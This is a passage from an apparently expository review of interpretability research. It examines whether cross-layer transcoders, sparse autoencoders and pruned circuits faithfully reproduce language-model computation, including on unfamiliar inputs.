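In the Boolean network, a CLT replaced a two-step calculation with a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence that something similar happens in real language models. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they trained jointly in the same way, the number was similar across layers.

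They also compared a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B with a public set of PLTs. For each prompt, they added up the positive connections in the graph to the model's most likely next token, and calculated what share came from features in layers 0 to n:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell\le n}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{e\in E_\ell} w_e}$$

E_ℓ is the set of connections from features in layer ℓ, and w_e is the weight of connection e. With PLTs, the share rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly everything came from layers 0 and 1. (The researchers describe 60 prompts in their text and 45 in the caption to the results, a discrepancy that the paper's abstract does not resolve.)

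A CLT that skipped steps would probably show this pattern, but a faithful CLT could also favour early layers, because it merges features that PLTs have to represent again in every layer. The measurements can't distinguish this intended merging from a shortcut. The public CLT and PLTs for Gemma also came from different teams, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

The researchers' proposed remedy is a penalty based on the summed lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, but it may not help much. Someone who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with such a penalty saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh function may have weakened the penalty's effect, or the early layers may have many active features for another reason.

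A researcher can tell a merged feature from a skipped step by blocking the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should largely survive if both layers are only strengthening the same feature, but fail if the later layer depends on something the earlier one has just computed. This test is easy in the Boolean network, where each value has its own direction, but much harder in a language model.

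The two kinds of transcoder can differ greatly on a single prompt, as they do on the MIT licence, a standard text distributed with a lot of software. The licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT graph has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The graph suggests that the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a few memorised details about the licence.

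The CLT graph has features that promote forms of "sell" but no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its important features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude that the model has simply memorised the passage.

The verb-list features were active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence with a similar list, suppression again moved the model towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

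These results make it likely that the direction found by the PLTs has a real grammatical effect in Gemma, but they don't establish how the model activates it when it recites the licence. A CLT feature in layer 0 could write the same direction into the outputs of layers 22 and 25, where the PLTs have their verb-list features, and suppressing that direction would then have the same effect on the answer. Choosing between the two accounts would require removing information about the list from the layers in between and checking whether the later MLP layers still promote the present tense. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT's account of this prompt could be correct and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

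The licence example and Birardi and Paulo's exchanges between states use CLTs from the same public release for Gemma 2 2B. Features from this release can change an answer from one capital to another far more reliably than random features, even though the release's graphs place almost all the influence in the first two layers. An intervention can therefore confirm that a group of features controls an answer without showing how many steps the model takes to reach it.

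## Inputs unlike those the substitute was trained on

The interventions on Claude and Gemma mostly used ordinary prompts, similar to the substitutes' training data. If a substitute computes something different from its model, the difference may appear only on inputs unlike that data.

Suppose an MLP layer records how many brackets are open at some point in a text, and its substitute learns from text that never has more than three open at once. Let x be the number of open brackets:

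$$\text{layer}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad \text{substitute}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$$

| Open brackets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Substitute's output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The substitute's second feature is never active on the training text. It adds nothing to the error or the sparsity penalty there, so neither would lead training to remove it. Olah's memorised data point was detectable in the Jacobian, but here the substitute's derivatives also match the original's for any x below 3. The difference appears only on texts with four or more open brackets.

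Ameisen and colleagues accept that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might learn a fundamentally different function from the model's, even if it has zero error on its training data. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every layer make this less likely.

### An early study of simplified models

Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested the problem before SAEs became common. They trained transformers on tasks with a clear division between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then simplified the attention layers. In attention, each position in the text has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the share of position i's attention that goes to position j is (apart from a scaling factor)

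$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

One simplification was projection, which keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. Another was clustering, which replaces each vector with the average of its group. Friedman and colleagues then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

The first task used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Strings such as ([]) and {<>} have the same structure but different kinds of bracket. The simplified model agreed closely with the original on structures from the training data, but less closely on new ones.

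The second task was completing computer code, using a model trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying the model again hurt its performance more on the unfamiliar languages than on Java.

In many of these cases, the original model worked on the new inputs but the simplified one did not. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised. This mistake is easy to make with projection because it ranks directions by how much they vary on familiar data, and a direction that barely varies there may distinguish unfamiliar structures.

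A third simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, and the resulting model generalised better than the original. A likely reason is that ordinary attention becomes diluted in long inputs. If the right position scores 4 points higher than every other, it receives 86 per cent of the attention when there are 9 others and 36 per cent when there are 99. The simplified version gives it 100 per cent in both cases.

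The study used small models, and projection and clustering are cruder than an SAE. But it tested whether good agreement on familiar inputs predicts good agreement on unfamiliar ones, which substitution tests usually leave out.

### SAEs on new kinds of text

SAEs can also become much less accurate on text unlike their training data. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on English educational web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variation in activations on general text. They then tested it on three specialised collections of text and, for each collection, trained a small second SAE on the first one's errors. Each second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active per token.

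| Text | Explained variance, first SAE | Explained variance, both SAEs | Model's loss, first SAE | Model's loss, both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 |

The losses are comparable only within a row, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. On Russian, the extra features lowered the loss by 2.66, which made the right token about 14 times as probable on average. Most of the damage therefore came from the first SAE, not from any difficulty Qwen has with Russian.

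The drop is not always this large. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 0.672 of the variation on general text and 0.657 on Russian. The two SAEs differ in both their training and the model they describe, so either difference could explain the smaller drop.

The first SAE seems mainly to have lacked features for the new text, since adding a few repaired so much. That would make it an incomplete description of the model, which is a less serious fault than being a wrong one. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found a similar effect with medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variation on medical text than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. As in the toy models, SAEs mostly learn what is common in their training data. But specialising can make an SAE worse on general text.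 When Koriagin and colleagues retrained their whole SAE on UN debates, its explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515.

New combinations of familiar concepts may cause a different problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts. The training data contain the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each activation, recovered all three concepts. An SAE computes its active features in one step, using weights and thresholds fixed by training. These can work for the overlaps between concepts in the training data but fail for others. In that case, adding features wouldn't help, because the SAE already has one for each concept.

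The training text can also be unfamiliar to the model itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B on text the model had generated, and 29 per cent of the features recurred with another random seed. With SAEs trained on collections of instructions, which Pythia had not been trained to follow, 13 to 22 per cent recurred. But for a smaller Pythia model, two of the three instruction collections gave almost the same result as the generated text, and for most other models ordinary web text gave more consistent features than generated text.

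Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", which are active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Such features are not necessarily fake, because the model also computes something on random tokens, and the features may describe that computation correctly.

### Realigning a transcoder

Changing the data is a stricter test of a transcoder. An MLP layer applies the same weights to every input, so a transcoder that fully captured the layer's computation would need no adjustment for new text.

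*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting transcoders to new text helps, sometimes a great deal. The paper tested transcoders on web text from after the model's training, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make models invent facts. Its method keeps the rule for when each feature is active and changes only the direction each feature adds to the transcoder's output, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. The table shows how much the model's loss changes when the transcoder replaces the layer.

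| Model and transcoder | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts that invite invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, unchanged | 0.0281 | 0.0201 | 0.0473 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained on the new text | 0.0218 | 0.0015 | 0.2763 |
| GPT-2 small, realigned | 0.0167 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia 1.4B, unchanged | 0.0278 | 0.0300 | 0.0354 |
| Pythia 1.4B, retrained on the new text | 0.0405 | 0.0329 | 0.0305 |
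| Pythia 1.4B, realigned | 0.0269 | 0.0230 | 0.0276 |

In GPT-2 small, new writing directions removed about 97 per cent of the change in loss on the last kind of prompt, so the old directions must have been an approximation that suited the old data. In Pythia the improvement was 3 to 23 per cent, so most of the error there had another source.

Lim and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. The activations on new text vary most in different directions from those on the old text, and the transcoder's main writing directions no longer line up with them. Let Π_new and Π_TC be the projections onto the r main directions of the new activations and of the transcoder. The mismatch is Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_TC‖, and they prove that

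$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2\ \le\ \text{extra projection error}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where λ₁ to λ_d measure, in descending order, how strong the new activations are along each of their d main directions. The extra error is what the transcoder's r directions miss beyond what the best r directions would miss.

The proof covers projection onto a set of directions, but a transcoder's output also depends on which features are active. This dependence matters in the accompanying experiment, which scored transcoders by how far the model's prediction fell after the 32 most important features were removed, with a larger fall counting as better. Reducing the mismatch from 7.63 to 0 lowered this score from 0.74 to 0.44, while the full method left a mismatch of 1.59 and scored 0.96. Misaligned directions are therefore at most part of the explanation.

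Realignment also changes what the features mean. A feature that is active on the same tokens as before but writes in a new direction affects later layers differently, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who had labelled the features by their effects would have to recheck the labels.

### Labels that don't transfer

A feature can remain active and accurate on new data without doing what its label suggests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered. They chose the features using short passages paired with questions, some of which could not be answered from the passage. They then tried the same features on other kinds of question, such as the value of n × t given n but not t, or the age of a celebrity versus that of someone with a made-up name.

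The best features were right about 80 per cent of the time on the original kind of question, compared with about 90 per cent for a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Both gave uneven results on the other kinds. Several features and the classifier did well on the equations, for example, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions and the classifier did badly on celebrities. Combining several features improved the results on the original questions but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature.

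Since the classifier had the same trouble, the SAE is probably not the only cause. Gemma may have no single representation of answerability, or the original questions may share some other property that a search picks up instead. Heindrich and colleagues found good features for several of the other tasks, but the search on the original questions had not selected them. So a label based on one dataset can be wrong even if the SAE contains a suitable feature.

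### Visible and silent failures

Sometimes a substitute's failure on an unfamiliar input is obvious. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters and mixed capitals, for malware that would search for passwords, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active later in the prompt, but nobody could trace where they came from, because an error node has no inputs.

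The graph explains very little here, but the large error terms make that clear. The bracket-counting substitute's error of 2 at five open brackets would be a similar warning.

Researchers can use such errors as an automatic check. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE features to steer an image classifier, and measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that share is too large, the method does not steer the classifier. This check brought accuracy back towards that of the unsteered classifier where steering would have done harm, and kept most of the benefit where the SAE was reliable.

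A silent failure gives no such warning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, provides a clear case, although with pruned circuits instead of learned substitutes. Pruning searches for a small part of a model that can do a task without the rest. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders, so two rules worked equally well:

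- use the pronoun that fits the first name;
- use the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name.

The rules disagree if both people are men or both are women. The original model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did the task well. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched. The circuits that failed this way were small and easy to read, and their performance on the original sentences didn't distinguish them from the circuits that used the right rule.

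Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because the method that prunes them doesn't directly optimise the model's loss, but wants someone to check whether they also lead to wrong predictions about unseen prompts. Error terms wouldn't settle this, because they measure how well the transcoder reproduces the activations on one prompt, but readers usually generalise from the graph to prompts that nobody has run. The errors can also be zero when the transcoder's steps are wrong, as happened with the CLT that represented a two-step Boolean circuit as a lookup table.

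### Is faithfulness more than good prediction?

That CLT led to an argument about what faithfulness means. A commenter on the forum post that became *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different outputs. Inputs other than 1 and −1 would be an easy place to look. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs.

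Lange, one of the post's authors, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on other data, but thought faithfulness requires more. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but their circuits would be different. In Lange's view, a CLT is meant to teach people how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction everywhere would not be enough for that.

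The two positions differ less than they seem to if predictions include the effects of interventions. For example, adding 1 to the running total in repeated addition raises the answer by 1, while adding 1 to the product for the tens digit in long multiplication raises it by 10. Anyone who wants to edit the model or monitor one of its intermediate steps needs to know which method it uses, even if both methods always give the same answer.

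Perfect agreement is also less likely in a real network than in Lange's example. Multiplying by 1,000 takes 999 additions but only a few digit-by-digit products, so a network with a fixed number of layers would probably run out of steps for repeated addition long before it did for digit-by-digit multiplication. Different mechanisms will often give different answers on some inputs, which supports the commenter's proposal as a practical test, but finding those inputs is difficult.

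Even in a tiny network, testing on unfamiliar inputs can fail to identify a single circuit. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* (2026) describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. The network is small enough to search every possible subcircuit, and several gave the right answer on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10), did not clearly separate the two best candidates. In a second network, trained without noise, the candidates differed more, but one handled noise better and another handled larger inputs better.
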